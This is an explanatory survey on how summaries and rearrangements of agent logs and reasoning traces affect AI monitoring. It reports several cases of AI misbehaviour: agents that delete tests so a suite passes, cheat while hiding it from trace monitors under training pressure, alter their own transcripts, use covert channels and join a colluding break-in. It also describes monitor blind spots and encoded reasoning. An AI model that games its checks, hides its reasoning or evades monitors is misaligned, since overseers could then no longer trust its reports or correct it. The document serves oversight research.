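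Access to the source helps more than extra judges. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, changed numbers or names in true statements and asked three small models whether the altered statements were correct. All three missed the same changed number about 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and the same changed name 18 times as often. When the same models could read a trusted reference text, no error got past all three. A checker that reads only a summary has no such reference, so it should also receive the raw record.

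### Keeping the raw record

All of these checks require the raw record. For example, *When LLMs Meet Cunning Texts* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces FLUB, a benchmark that tests whether models can spot faulty reasoning and wordplay in texts from a Chinese forum known for deliberately silly posts. One post argues that since people are 70% water, seven people in ten must be water in disguise.

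The researchers collected 9,927 posts and ended with 834 texts. Human annotators, not models, removed irrelevant posts, extracted the illogical part from each of the rest and rewrote it as a complete sentence. The cleaning also anonymised users, removed sensitive information and filtered out impolite posts. The paper includes a *datasheet*, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made. In it, the researchers answered "No" to the question of whether they had saved the raw data as well as the cleaned version, for instance to support unanticipated uses.

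This probably did little harm to the benchmark's purpose, since the annotators were trying to preserve the fallacies. But Li and colleagues don't report how many posts they dropped for rudeness and how many for irrelevance. Without the original posts, nobody can use the dataset to check whether a fallacy is harder to spot in an insulting post, or whether the rewriting made the fallacies more obvious. Storing the 9,927 short posts would have taken little space. Some of them may still be on the forum, but matching them to the rewritten sentences would be slow and uncertain.

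A pipeline that processes agent logs should keep the raw logs unedited, give each one a permanent identifier, and store every processed version separately. Overwriting a log with its cleaned version permanently deletes whatever the cleaning removed.

### Links and quotations

An archive helps only if overseers can find the right passage in it, so each claim in a summary should link to the log entries that support it. In the refund example, "resolved the test failure" would link to entries 5 and 6, where an overseer would see the deletion command. The next section describes tests of displays built this way. Links can help overseers catch wrong or misleading claims, but not events the summary omits, because those events have no claim to click on.

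Checking summaries against the source has a modest measured benefit. Lee and colleagues had two models write candidate summaries, then had an agent look up their disagreements in the filing and choose the better-supported candidate. This cut the rate of changed verdicts from 31.5% to 19.5%. Instructing one model to preserve caveats and comparisons achieved most of that reduction, lowering the rate to 21.2%. The agent did worse when it could edit the candidates, so the researchers only let it choose between them.

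Extraction rules out rewordings like the one in the refund example, and it can also keep small words that change the meaning. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to "use type hints everywhere" (type hints are notes in a program about what kind of data it expects). The summary records a preference for type hints but drops "everywhere", while a field that stores the user's exact words keeps it.

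Extraction can still omit needed facts. *KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether condensed texts preserved every fact needed to answer a question, including qualifiers and views that appeared in only one sentence. The best general model, which restated the text, succeeded in 66.8% of cases. Two dedicated extractive tools succeeded in fewer than 10%, even though they kept more text. The general models were given instructions and examples showing what to preserve, which may explain part of the gap.

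Other results favour extraction. *S2G-RAG* (2026) compared ways of condensing documents for a question-answering system. Its sentence extractor led to more correct answers than a model's summaries did, while keeping slightly less text. But copying fragments can also be worse than restating. When Lee and colleagues used a tool that deletes individual words it rates as uninformative, the verdict changed on about half the filings. The quality of the selection seems to matter more than whether the tool copies or restates.

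A mixed format often makes sense for agent logs. *Structured Distillation for Personalized Agent Memory* (2026) describes a system that paraphrases each decision but copies error messages, parameter names and file paths exactly, and keeps the full exchange available. For the refund log, this format would preserve the name of the deleted file.

### Versions and labels

A builder who finds a fault in last month's summaries needs to know which model and prompt produced them. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) warns that a general model name such as "gpt-4o" can point to a different model after an update, while a dated one such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" stays fixed. The builder also needs the prompt's exact wording, because *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that prompts with the same meaning but different wording could produce significantly different labels, especially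 on questions of interpretation. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends recording the prompt, the model version, the settings and the time of each request.

Even a complete record may not allow a rerun. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models named in the study were no longer available on August 17, 2026. Builders should therefore store the helper model's outputs as well, or use an open-weight model and keep a copy. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) suggests keeping a fixed set of test items, rerunning it whenever the model version changes, and pausing if agreement shifts by more than a preset amount. For a helper step, that set should consist of raw records with known flaws.

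The order of work matters too. If someone had labelled the raw log first in the refund example, the label would have been right whatever the summary left out. Labelling first also gives the builder a baseline for estimating survival rates.

It may be impractical for people to read every raw log, but a monitor can label all of them while people label a random sample. Each label must then stay attached to the text that the labeller read. In the South African example, a later correction broke that connection.

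### Privacy

Privacy is a serious reason not to keep everything. Raw transcripts can reveal users' illnesses, employers and children's names. An archive of them can leak, and curious staff can browse it. A company may also have promised users that it will delete their data after a set time, or the law may require it to.

A builder can address much of this by keeping less, for example by storing the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the rest, then deleting everything else once the checks are finished. The random sample is essential because flags raised on summaries come only from flaws that survived the summariser, so an archive of flagged transcripts alone would make the helper step look nearly perfect. The drawback is that anyone who later thinks of a new flaw to look for can search only the stored transcripts.

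The helper model can also replace personal details without making the text vague. Replacing a school's name with "[School A]" rather than "a school" shows that the user had a particular school in mind, and lets readers tell when two messages refer to the same one. A separate file with much tighter access can hold the real names for emergencies. Running the helper model on the company's own machines keeps the text away from outside providers, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends considering local models where data rules are strict.

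Invented test transcripts with planted flaws avoid the problem because they contain no real person's data. A builder can keep them indefinitely and run every new version of the helper model on them.

Threats are the hardest case because the details that make a threat credible, such as when someone leaves work and which way they walk home, often also identify the victim. Placeholders that hide the victim's identity will therefore tend to hide how credible the threat is. For these records it makes more sense to keep the exact text for a limited time, let very few people open it, and log each time they do.

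## Summarising transcripts for an overseer

Anthropic built its summarising monitor for a feature, released in October 2024, that lets Claude operate a computer. The company expected some kinds of abuse, such as spam and fraud, and worried about others it couldn't anticipate. Monitors at the time were mostly classifiers, models that score one interaction at a time for particular types of harm. A classifier can't recognise a click farm from one click, and it usually detects only the harms its developers trained it on.

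### Summaries of summaries

Sumers and colleagues used a two-level system, in which one model summarises each interaction and another uses a batch of those summaries to report on a user's activity, sorting it into types and analysing the harm it might do. Anthropic keeps the exact first-level prompt secret to make the summariser harder to attack. The method adapts recursive summarisation, which Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used in 2021 to summarise whole books by summarising passages and then summarising those summaries.

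Reviewers also need to know which reports to open first, so the prompt defines several tiers of harm, with examples of each. The model assigns a tier along with its summary, and can do this for one interaction or for a user's whole pattern of activity.

A human reviewer first reads the report on a user and, if it seems to describe a violation, opens the interactions it cites and a random sample of others. The random sample matters because the model chose the citations and may have picked those that best fit its conclusion. Anthropic restricts access to the summaries as tightly as to the originals.

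The best evidence for the system is that it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which Sumers and colleagues' list of harms didn't explicitly cover. They had told the model to flag plainly harmful activity even if the list didn't describe it. A summary can evidently preserve a flaw that its instructions don't specifically mention, at least when the flaw is that blatant. Apart from the work of known red-teamers, the worst behaviour the system found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. There may have been little serious misuse so soon after the launch, but the result would look the same if the summaries had left it out.

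### What a score of 98% can hide

Anthropic's staff checked the first level by comparing summaries with the original interactions, some from internal red-teaming and some from real use. They graded each summary "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No" for accuracy (nothing invented) and for completeness (nothing important missing). "Mostly" meant only minor deficiencies. The summariser was the late-2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Raters gave "Mostly" or better to 96% of its summaries for accuracy and 98% for completeness.

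These scores are good, but they are averages over all interactions, and harmful interactions are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 interactions are harmful and all 10 of their summaries leave out the harm. If the other 990 summaries are complete, the overall score is 99%, which is better than Anthropic's, even though the survival rate for harm is zero.

The overall score does set a lower limit on performance for harmful interactions, but the limit depends on how common they are in the sample. If C is the overall completeness and b is the share of interactions that are harmful, the lowest possible completeness among the harmful ones is:

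c_min = max(0, 1 − (1 − C) / b)

For a C of 98%, this gives:

| Harmful share of the sample | Lowest possible completeness for harmful interactions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0% |
| 2% | 0% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 50% | 96% |

Sumers and colleagues describe their sample as diversified, and it included red-teaming, so the share of harmful interactions was probably well above that of ordinary traffic. The actual result is therefore likely to be better than the top row. But they don't report that share or the sample size, and they don't score the harmful interactions separately. A builder who runs the same check should report that separate score, even if it means adding harmful examples to get enough of them.

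Raters are also less likely to notice what a summary left out when the original is long, and some of these interactions ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If a rater skims the original and misses the same detail as the summariser, the incomplete summary gets full marks.

Some details also matter only across many interactions. A user might ask Claude to post a five-star restaurant review under the name Anna Keller. If the summary says "The user posted a positive restaurant review", few raters would object to the missing name. But if the same user posts 300 such reviews under 300 names, the names are the evidence of fraud, and the second-level model never sees them. A first-level prompt meant to support this kind of detection has to preserve names, times and addresses that look trivial in a single interaction.

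The second-level reports are harder to grade because they contain more inference. The team found them highly reliable, and measured the harm labels by precision (the share of flagged users who had really broken the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breakers the system flagged). However, reviewers compared these labels with their own judgements and opened the raw interactions only when a report looked bad, so they would have counted a user as innocent if the first-level summaries had left out the misconduct. This procedure can measure precision accurately, but it will tend to overstate recall.

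### Later use and an outside test

Anthropic continued to use the method. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) reports that it helped the company find and ban the accounts in a set of case studies, one of which concerned influence networks run for several clients. By August of that year, the company was also using it to monitor harmful cyber activity. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes this use but gives no new accuracy figures. These reports show that some serious misuse can still be detected after both levels of summary. They can't show how much is missed, because the case studies include only accounts that were flagged.

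Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test outside Anthropic in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They gave agents 52 malicious computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or deleting system logs, and asked other models to detect them. Monitors that judged the agent's actions one step at a time typically caught 65% to 85% of the tasks. Anthropic's two-level method improved on this by up to 13%, and helped Claude 4 Sonnet more than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

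The improvement makes sense, because single actions are often ambiguous. Copying photographs into another folder may be a backup or the first step of a theft, and a monitor that considers the whole sequence is more likely to tell which. But Tian and colleagues still judged the monitoring unreliable, and their measure counts only malicious tasks caught, not false alarms. The test is therefore decent evidence for looking at actions together, but because most runs ended within ten steps, it is weak evidence about compressing very long logs.

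### A rule against one particular loss

If builders already know that summaries lose certain information, they can also write a rule to keep it. *Hodoscope* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for AI agents, includes a prompt for summarising each action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for why. The prompt includes a rule that the model must never describe a failed action as if it had succeeded.

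For the refund log, the separate summaries would be more useful than the rule about failure. The deletion would get its own two lines, perhaps "Delete a test file" and "For making the test suite pass", so the helper model could hardly describe it as part of a repair. The rule about failure wouldn't apply, because the deletion command worked. The summaries would also omit the drop from 42 tests to 41, because the prompt forbids summarising the content of successful output.

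The second line is also risky because it asks the model to infer a motive, and the model may add a plausible but unsupported reason, as models did with the French citizens' opinions. These choices suit the prompt's purpose, which is to produce near-identical summaries of the same action in different projects, presumably so that unusual actions stand out. Anyone using it to judge individual runs instead would want to add the changed test counts and drop the motives, or at least label them as guesses.

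### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

The overseers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in relied on helper models for nearly all of their reading. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. Even at an average of one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 working years to finish them. The team therefore gave most of the work to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits.

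Like Anthropic's system, the team's main procedure had two levels. It began with twelve sweeps, each for one type of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or trying to alert them. In each sweep, Sol went through every transcript one stretch at a time, listed the relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. An analysis agent then read the top-rated entries and a random selection of others, went back to some transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read write-ups and checked passages by hand where they could.

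METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, the analysis agent failed to call the malicious code change with an innocent description deceptive. The second analysis agent defended the milder reading, arguing that the intruder had approval from the other agents on their shared message board and, as far as it knew, perhaps from the repository's owner. But the other agents were accomplices and couldn't authorise a break-in, and an agent using stolen credentials had little reason to believe the owner had approved. An overseer who read only the write-ups would have had to spot this weakness without seeing the transcript.

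The investigators also worried that the same habit could cause the opposite distortion, making the agents' plans seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

The sweeps also missed cases. One sweep found at least 96 agents that had altered their own transcripts, but the investigators knew of several more it had missed, including the agent that founded the message board. They attributed most of these misses to complicated activity that Sol had trouble following. An earlier, more general sweep for deception had found none of the alterations, and the team added the specific sweep only after follow-up work turned up examples. Similarly, a sweep for deleted messages found a communication channel that the sweep for such channels had missed.

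The results depended heavily on how Sol interpreted the question. Its narrow reading gave a figure of at least 20% for agents interested in altering their transcripts. Earlier estimates with looser criteria, which also counted some other kinds of tampering, were around 50%. Much of either percentage reflects the wording of the category, but a reader who sees only one would naturally take it as a fact about the agents.

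Some errors were inventions or omissions. One analysis agent made up differences between two sets of transcripts. Another left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators took some time to notice. A third, which they had told to look for anything interesting, made many claims that proved unfounded when checked, though it also found some real conflicts between agents.

The agents also produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve final sweeps, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of this material, so reading the analysis became the new bottleneck.

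The team had no real protection against a dishonest analyst either. About 5% of the agents in the incident were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model the investigators relied on to read the evidence. They were also concerned that reading about so much collusion could make the model more likely to collude. A second model from another developer would have removed the conflict of interest, but not the blind spots that models share.

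Analysis agents did much better on questions with checkable answers. To find out how complete their data was, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the message board and told an agent to find the action that sent each one. It found the action for 93 and identified a likely sender for six of the other seven. Anyone can confirm such an answer by opening the transcript at that action. The investigators also had agents help estimate the missing times of some actions, and tested the method by hiding times they already knew. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but a few were off by hours in stretches with little timing information.

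Failed searches are less reliable than successful ones. In an earlier, smaller set of transcripts, the team's search found the senders of only 3 of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI later searched the same set more thoroughly and found the senders of 6.

The investigators thought a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. They had also improved the results somewhat by changing their prompts. But they did not have enough time and considered a similar investigation without AI completely infeasible. This is a fair reply, and the earlier arithmetic about reading plans supports it.

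The reply justifies using the agents, but some findings are still less reliable than others. When METR quotes an agent deciding to join the attack, someone can check the quotation against the transcript. The finding that only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and that none did so, depends on a sweep having caught nearly every case. It may well be true, but it is less certain than the quotation because other sweeps in the same investigation missed cases that the team later found by other means.

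### Organising the record without rewriting it

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a helper step in which a program groups related pieces of the record without writing any prose. The monitor then reads the original words in this new arrangement, which the researchers call an *Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph*.

For an agent's log, the program works as follows:

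1. It divides the log into units of evidence, such as a paragraph of the agent's message or a command together with its result. Each unit keeps its original text, an identifier and its position in the log.
2. It groups the units into *behaviours*. Each behaviour links a demand, an action and a response.
3. It gathers related behaviours into *scopes*, roughly one for each task, and links scopes where the log shows an explicit connection.
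4. It presents the behaviours scope by scope, in their original order within each, and marks the latest scope as current.

No language model helps build the graph, so this step can't soften a phrase or add a motive. In the refund log, the user's request, the deletion command and the closing claim that all tests pass would probably end up in the same behaviour. The monitor would then read the claim near the command that undermines it, both in their original words.

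The program handles a codebase in a similar way, except that each behaviour consists of a condition, an operation and a result. It ranks folders by their relevance to the task document. The monitor chooses files, and the program shows it the matching code, any directly connected code and the relevant passages of the document.

### Three test sets

Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to evaluate the method. The benchmark has three sets of 100 software examples, which test whether a monitor can identify decisions that a user should check.

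In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted 484 requirements from the documents that describe the programs. The monitor has to find the choices in the code that the remaining text doesn't settle, such as how an evaluation scores unanswered questions. In SilentSwap, they planted five flaws in each program. Each flaw contradicts the program's document but passes the existing tests, for example by accepting answers with a similar meaning where the document requires an exact match. A separate test for each flaw confirmed that it changed what the program did.

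FeedbackTrace is closest to ordinary transcript review. It uses real sessions between programmers and coding agents, and stops each one just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor must name the decision the agent should have asked the user about and cite one or two pieces of evidence. In one session, an agent's clean-up step risked deleting data the user wanted to keep. The set contains only decisions that users noticed and complained about, so it omits unnoticed ones, which may be harder to detect.

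The table gives the FeedbackTrace results for all eight models, each of which read the sessions both directly and through the graph. Two other models scored the named decision, giving full credit for a match and half credit for a partial match. A citation counts as correct if it includes at least one piece of evidence from the reference answer.

| Monitor | Decision score, direct reading | Decision score, graph | Correct citation, direct reading | Correct citation, graph |
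|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.0 | 48.5 | 53% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.3 | 50.8 | 54% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.0 | 49.3 | 55% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37.8 | 48.0 | 48% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 41.5 | 48.0 | 54% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25.8 | 28.0 | 34% | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.0 | 50.5 | 55% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 44.3 | 51.8 | 51% | 57% |

The gains are mostly modest, and a difference of four points means four sessions. But the graph did better than direct reading in 67 of 72 comparisons (nine measures for each model across the three sets), tied in one and did worse in four.

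GPT-5.6 Terra had two of the four losses, scoring slightly lower on FeedbackTrace for the decision it named and for how well its evidence supported the reference decision. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the other two, becoming slightly worse at finding the requirements missing from SpecGAP documents and at asking useful questions about them. No loss exceeded 2.5 points. The tie was GPT-5.6 Sol's score for explaining the planted changes in SilentSwap.

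On SilentSwap, the graph raised scores for locating the changed lines by between 5 and 23 points, but raised scores for explaining the changes by less than 5. The explanation measure is harsher, giving no credit unless a monitor explains at least four of the five changes correctly, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable. Still, it seems easier to show a model the right code than to get the model to understand it.

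An audit of the failures supports this. For three of the models, the researchers checked whether the necessary evidence was in view when a monitor using the graph went wrong. In FeedbackTrace, it always was. In the two code sets, by one judge's scores, it was in view in 69–81% of failures. In the rest, the monitor hadn't chosen the right file or the program hadn't shown the relevant part of it. A helper step can therefore preserve every flaw and still leave a model overseer missing about half of them.

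### Length, false alarms and the wrong arrangement

The monitors did worse on longer sessions. When they read FeedbackTrace sessions directly, they gave a correct citation in 67% of the shortest third and 42% of the longest third, averaged over three models. The graph raised the figure for the longest third by about 11 points, closing less than half of the gap. Its effect on the shorter sessions was less consistent, and two of the three models did slightly worse with it in one of the length groups.

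The main results don't measure false alarms, because every example contains something worth reporting. Sun and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with 50 examples that called for a report and 50 that didn't, again with three models. The graph raised the detection rate in all nine comparisons and lowered the false alarm rate in eight. In the ninth, GPT-5.6 Luna's false alarm rate on SilentSwap rose from 52% to 58%.

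Some of the improved false alarm rates are still too high for routine use. On FeedbackTrace, GLM-5.3 detected 46% of the cases by direct reading and 54% with the graph, while its false alarm rate fell from 36% to 16%. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 transcripts deserved a report, GLM-5.3 with the graph would correctly flag 54 and wrongly flag 1,584. About one flag in 30 would be right, compared with about one in 78 by direct reading. Luna would be almost useless for this, since it raised false alarms on 84% of the harmless sessions even with the graph.

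The arrangement of the evidence matters even when the words stay the same. In one experiment, the researchers kept the scopes and all the evidence but stopped grouping the units into behaviours. Correct citations on FeedbackTrace fell by 4 points for Luna, which left it level with direct reading, and by 12 for both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which left them 6 points below it. A log that a program has cut up and only partly reassembled can evidently be harder to follow than the original, probably because the commands no longer sit beside the requests that explain them.

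A similar problem appeared with RepoGraph, an existing tool that organises code by which functions call which. The researchers adapted it for the two code sets, where it scored lower than direct reading in 41 of 48 comparisons. It was designed to help agents find their way around code, and its arrangement did not suit comparing the code with a document.

The researchers also connected the graph to OpenAI's Codex and tried it on five research tasks. In one task, Codex on its own reported that a connection to an outside service had passed its checks, although the checks had only read a stored response. With the review system, Codex noticed this and told the user that the live connection had not been tested. Codex disclosed the key problem in all five tasks with the system and in none without it. But each task was run only once with the system and once without, and the system also gave Codex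 checklists and told it when to review, so the graph may explain only part of the difference.

### Choosing between a summary and an arrangement

The graph and Anthropic's summaries solve different problems. The summaries are short enough for a second model to consider many interactions together, while the graph leaves the monitor with much more to read. The longest FeedbackTrace session had about 327,000 tokens, while many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face incident had millions. A builder has to select or condense transcripts that long, even if a program arranges them well.

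Avoiding rewording doesn't prevent omissions either. For agent logs, the graph leaves out the system's opening instructions and any user message that isn't part of a behaviour. If the opening instructions said "never delete a test", the graph could show a monitor the deletion but not the rule it broke. The program at least makes the same omission in every log, so a builder can find it once and fix it, whereas a model may report a deletion accurately in one summary and describe it as a repair in the next.

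Sun and colleagues show that giving a monitor well-arranged evidence can work better than giving it the raw record, which is reason enough to try this wherever the relevant material fits into the monitor's context. They did not compare the graph with model-written summaries, so their results don't establish that arranging evidence works better than summarising it.

For larger collections, it makes sense to choose which transcripts to examine from their summaries, then judge them from the original text. Anthropic's reviewers already do something like this when they open the cited interactions and a random sample. The automatic search of raw logs for deleted tests, suggested earlier, works well alongside this, and a builder can extend it to changed permissions and failed commands. The search covers flaws the builder can list in advance, and the summaries give the overseer some chance of noticing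 others, as happened with the explosives.

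## Summarising or paraphrasing a model's reasoning

A reasoning trace can be the clearest evidence of what an agent was trying to do. In the refund log, for example, the agent wrote in its trace that removing the test would make the suite pass. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident worked from raw traces, but most people who don't work for a model's developer see only a summary written by another model.

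### Why developers show a summary

A raw trace can contain material that the developer wouldn't allow in an answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help making a dangerous chemical. The model may go over disallowed details before it decides to refuse, so showing the trace would reveal some of what the model withheld from its answer.

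Raw traces are also hard to read. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of how people look for errors in traces, often found the traces too long, repetitive and badly organised, and had trouble following the logic when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some complained that there was no summary. Developers also have a commercial reason not to show raw traces, because competitors can train their own models on them.

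*Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI providers offer, reports that OpenAI exposes only summaries of its models' reasoning, as a deliberate safety measure, while Anthropic returns raw traces to callers who request them. But *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Claude returns only a short summary, and that providers typically have a cheaper, less capable model write these summaries. An evaluator should therefore check what the provider returns for the exact model under test, and shouldn't report a summary as if it were the trace.

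### What outside evaluators lose

Baker and colleagues measured how much seeing the raw trace helps a monitor. While OpenAI was training one of its most advanced models on programming tasks, it used GPT-4o to monitor the model for cheating. Two cheats spread to nearly every task. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other caused the tests to be skipped. The researchers could find both afterwards with a simple text search, so they had a count to compare with the monitor's results.

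GPT-4o caught 95% of these cheats when it read the agent's trace as well as its actions and final output, compared with 60% without the trace. The share of its flags that matched one of the two cheats was similar, at 77% with the trace and 81% without, so the trace didn't lead it to flag everything.

A monitor that reads a summary will probably do better than one with no trace and worse than one with the full trace, but these results can't show how much better or worse. Comparing one model's raw traces with another model's summaries can't show this either, because one model may be easier to catch. A fair test would give the same monitor the same runs three times, with the raw traces, with the summaries and with neither. A provider can easily run this test, but an outside evaluator who receives only summaries can't.

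Some summaries are empty. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights in 30 cases about freedom of expression. They tried three prompts: one gave only basic instructions, one set out an expert's step-by-step method, and one had the model work out a method from the Court's official guide. OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens even though it doesn't show them, so the bill indicates how much the model reasoned.

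| Prompt | Empty summaries | Average reasoning tokens billed | Average tokens in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 50% | 1,709 | 1,341 |
| Expert's method | 20% | 2,016 | 963 |
| Method from the Court's guide | 7% | 3,550 | 1,230 |

If the percentages cover all 30 cases, they correspond to 15, 6 and 2 empty summaries. Empty summaries were less common when the model reasoned for longer, but three prompts and one model are too few to establish a pattern. Raina and colleagues call the gap a limit on disclosure, not a sign that the model had reasoned little. They chose to assess only the reasons the model gave in its answers, not the summaries.

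An evaluator who treats an empty summary as evidence of good behaviour will underestimate misbehaviour. If half the summaries are empty regardless of what the model did, at most half of the flaws that appear only in the reasoning can appear in the summaries. The evaluator should record, beside each summary, the number of reasoning tokens billed. A run with 2,000 reasoning tokens and an empty summary counts as unobserved.

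A partial summary is harder to recognise. On competition mathematics problems, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* found that Claude's hidden reasoning was about five times as long as the displayed summary. It also found that one summary in the sample covered only the formatting of the answer.

### Cleaning a copy

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (March 2025) recommends that developers leave the reasoning trace unrestricted and avoid strong training pressure on what it contains. If developers want to show users a version that complies with their policies, a separate model can summarise or sanitise the trace, so the original can remain an honest record.

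The case for using a helper model to clean reasoning is strongest when it edits a copy for users and the developer's monitor still reads the original. The sanitiser can then remove chemical details, insults and any talk of cheating without damaging the evidence. Even a bad sanitiser leaves the monitor's input unchanged, although it may mislead users.

The arrangement works only if the developer keeps the two versions separate during training as well as in storage. If the developer trains the reasoning model on users' ratings of the sanitised text, traces that happen to produce pleasant summaries will earn higher scores, and the model will learn to write more of them. The developer should use ratings of the summaries to train only the summariser.

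Outside evaluators receive the cleaned copy, and the original helps them only if the developer grants access to it, as OpenAI did for the Hugging Face investigation.

### What happens when training cleans the original

A developer could instead train the model to write acceptable traces. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. Lowering the score whenever a monitor finds talk of cheating in a trace seems a natural way to discourage cheating.

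In an invented example, an agent earns 1 point when all the tests pass and loses 0.5 when a monitor flags its trace. It can fix 30% of the bugs without cheating, and cheating always makes the tests pass.

| Behaviour | Average score, no penalty | Average score, penalty of 0.5 | Average score, penalty of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Cheating and writing about it | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
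| Cheating without writing about it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With the larger penalty, honest work scores better than open cheating, but silent cheating still scores best. Increasing the penalty further doesn't help, because it never applies to an agent that doesn't reveal its cheating. If the agent sometimes cheats silently by chance, training will tend to reinforce that behavior.

Baker and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a less advanced model on programming tasks in which it could edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. They counted an attempt as cheating if the program passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. At first, a light penalty on the trace produced a more capable agent that cheated no more than one trained without the penalty. After longer training, the penalised agent still cheated a good deal, though less often than the other agent,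 and the monitor missed almost all of its cheating.

In one example, the unpenalised agent wrote that it could make every test skip itself, then did so. The penalised agent wrote about where a counter in the program might be going wrong, then replaced the test's check with a line that did nothing. The monitor read only the trace. A monitor that also read the code changes would have had a reasonable chance of catching the penalised agent, though without the help of an honest trace.

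### Google's accidental penalty

A developer can apply this pressure without intending to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The detailed figures come from a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any model Google released.

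The report gives three figures, and each measures something different:

- The frequency of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61% over the course of training, relative to where it started.
- Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, again relative to the start.
- Among the attempts that did take a shortcut, the share in which the model never mentioned it rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

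The share of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell from 88.8% to 63.6% (the third figure), a relative fall of only 28%. The 61% fall in the first figure does not measure the change in the number of shortcuts discussed. The model probably also used fewer such words in the traces that did mention a shortcut.

If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and shortcuts rose in proportion to the suspicious features of its solutions, it would take 126 at the end. The number it discussed would fall from about 89 to 80, while the number it took without discussing them would rise from 11 to 46. A developer who searched the traces for suspicious words would see a 61% improvement, even though the model was cheating more.

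According to Cheng's quotation, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning. The penalty therefore probably caused the change in wording. This was one small run, and a larger model or a different penalty could behave differently. But the result agrees with OpenAI's, and Google gives it as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

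A sanitiser that removed 61% of the same words from a copy would not have done comparable harm, because the originals would still contain them. The penalty made the raw record itself less informative, so archiving it would not have preserved a better version.

Training pressure can keep talk of cheating out of a model's traces without targeting it. Developers often use a *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from drifting too far from its starting version during training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with this penalty learned to cheat while their traces described a genuine attempt at the problem. This may be because the starting version seldom writes about cheating, so the penalty discourages such text.

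*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reviews further cases, including one in which training penalised particular strings of text and the model began to encode its reasoning. The paper also summarises the argument that a trace is valuable for oversight because training has shaped it to help reach the answer, not to look a certain way.

### Rewording a trace to test for hidden content

Encoded reasoning is a worry because a model's later reasoning can draw on what it wrote earlier. For instance, the model could write "so" when it predicts that nobody will check a result and "therefore" when it predicts a check, then use that signal several paragraphs later. Either word would look innocent to an overseer.

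Paraphrasing can test whether a model relies on a code in the wording of its reasoning. A second model rewords the reasoning but keeps its meaning, and the first model continues from the new version. If the first model relied on a code, the rewording should disrupt it and performance should fall.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They reworded the beginning of each trace, had the model write the rest, and asked for its answer. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggested that the reasoning's usefulness didn't depend on its particular phrasing.

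Their published example also shows how hard it is to preserve the meaning. In the original trace, the model concluded that the only similarity between light and sound was that both are waves, and chose answer (C). The paraphrase kept the point about waves but dropped "only", and added that the two differ in many fundamental ways. It also omitted the choice of (C), perhaps so that the model would have to choose for itself.

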